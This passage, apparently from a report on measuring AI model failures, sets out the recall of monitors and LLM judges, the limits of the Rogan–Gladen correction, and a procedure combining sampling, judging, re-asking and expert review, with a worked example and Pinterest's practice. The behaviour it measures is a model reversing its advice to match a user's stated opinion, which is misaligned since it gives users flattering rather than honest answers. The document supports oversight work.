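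| 22% (2 of 9) | Problems caught by a monitor, as a share of the recurring problems that people found in simulated orders | Zhang and colleagues |
| 0% (0 of 23) | Defects caught by the same monitor, as a share of those that people confirmed in another batch | Zhang and colleagues |
| 34% to 54% | Correct choices by a judge, as a share of pairs in which only one rewrite fixed the user's complaint | Don-Yehiya and colleagues |
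| 14% (4 of 29) | Missed cases of user hostility, as a share of the checked messages that neither detector flagged | Zeng and colleagues |
| 70% AUROC | Not a share of failures, but the chance that the best detector ranks a stance reversal as more suspicious than a sound answer | Jiang and colleagues |
| 54% and 59% AUROC | The same chance for two judge models without training on examples | Jiang and colleagues |

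None of these figures measures recall against all real failures in live traffic. The 12% leaves out every failure the WildChat judge missed, and it would change with the mix of users. Visible failures were most overrepresented in software development, where users can often test the answer. The 90% is measured against another model's ratings.

An AUROC doesn't correspond to a single miss rate, because the miss rate depends on the threshold the operator sets for flagging answers. The earlier example detector, with an AUROC of 70%, caught half of the reversals and flagged 23% of sound answers. At a lower threshold, it would catch 80% of the reversals but flag 54% of sound answers.

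Combining the figures would mean multiplying shares of different things. Zhang and colleagues show the difficulty by putting their monitor's rough recall into the Rogan–Gladen correction. For a monitor that flags 10% of conversations and has a recall of 20%, the correction gives a true rate of 50% if there are no false alarms, but 33% if specificity is 95%. They present these results only as an illustration, because nobody had measured the specificity. Their recall is also a share of recurring problems, while the 10% is a share of conversations.

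The correction does not help with the batch in which the monitor flagged nothing. People found 23 defects in that batch, but when the flagged share is zero, the formula gives a prevalence of zero or less, whatever the monitor's recall.

### A combined procedure

An operator can measure its own miss rate by using the three methods together:

1. Draw a random sample from all traffic.
2. Run the judge on the sample, with the same instructions that it uses on the rest of the traffic.
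3. Re-ask the advice and opinion questions in the sample, with and without the user's opinion.
4. Send expert reviewers the conversations on which the two methods disagree, those that both flag, and a random selection of those that both pass.
5. Use the reviewers' labels to correct the judge's rate on all traffic.

Sampling comes first so that the later steps also cover conversations the judge passes. The judge comes next because it is cheap. Re-asking costs more and suits only some questions, but it produces evidence that isn't in the transcript. Experts come last because their time is the most expensive, and by then the operator knows where it will be most useful.

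Reviewers should first read each conversation and record a verdict without knowing what the other methods found. They can then look at the answers the model gave when the user stated no opinion, and revise the verdict if those answers show that the model changed its advice without good reason. Another reviewer should try to refute each suspected failure. Zhang and colleagues added such a step and confirmed only 85 of 147 suspected problems.

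In an invented example, the sample of 5,000 contains 500 advice and opinion questions.

| Judge | Re-asking | Conversations | Reviewed | Failures found | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | Answers shift | 30 | 30 | 27 | 27 |
| Flags | No shift | 20 | 20 | 8 | 8 |
| Passes | Answers shift | 50 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Passes | No shift | 400 | 100 | 2 | 8 |
| Total | | 500 | 200 | 62 | 68 |

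The reviewers read a quarter of the 400 conversations that both methods passed, so each failure they found there counts as four. The estimated prevalence is 68 out of 500, or 13.6%. The judge flagged 35 of those 68, a recall of 51%.

Re-asking helps reviewers find more failures for the same amount of reading. They read 150 of the 450 conversations the judge had passed and found 27 failures. A random 150 would have contained only about 11.

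If the reviewers had skipped the conversations that both methods passed, they would have calculated the judge's recall as 35 out of 60, or 58%. Those conversations are the main source of uncertainty. The reviewers checked 100 of the 400 and found 2 failures, which is compatible with anything from 2 to 28 failures in the full set. That range alone puts the judge's recall between 40% and 56%.

To correct the rate for all traffic, suppose that the month's million conversations include 100,000 advice and opinion questions, and that the judge flags 9,000 of them. In the sample, 70% of its flags were real failures, as were an estimated 7.3% of the conversations it passed:

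9,000 × 0.70 + 91,000 × 0.073 ≈ 13,000 failures

The operator would therefore report a prevalence of about 13%, not the 9% that the judge flagged. For the other 4,500 conversations in the sample, where re-asking doesn't apply, reviewers can check the conversations the judge flagged and a random selection of those it passed.

At the assumed prices, running the judge on all traffic costs $5,000, re-asking 500 questions costs $2,650 including the rewriting, and having two experts read 200 conversations costs $4,000. Skipping the re-asking and having both experts read all 500 conversations would cost $10,000. That is only $3,350 more than re-asking 500 questions and having the experts read 200 conversations, so a small operator might reasonably choose it. But the experts would have to guess how the model would have answered someone with a different opinion.

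Pinterest has run a similar system daily for over a year to measure the prevalence of content that breaks its rules. According to Dobi and colleagues, it draws a random sample weighted towards widely seen and risky content, then corrects for the weights. A language model labels the sample, and people check a random part of it. Labelling with the model was more than ten times cheaper and about 15 times faster than human review alone, with decisions of comparable quality. The resulting estimates correlated only weakly with user reports.

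Pinterest draws the human-checked cases from the same random sample because convenient examples could misstate the model's error rates. It normally publishes the uncorrected figure internally, and applies the Rogan–Gladen correction when the false alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence or when the gap between the model and human labels could be mistaken for a real trend. When the figure jumps, staff relabel the same sample and send the cases that most affect it to experts before they accept the change as real. An AI operator could use the same check after a model update. It would also need to re-ask for neutral answers, because the existing ones came from the old model.
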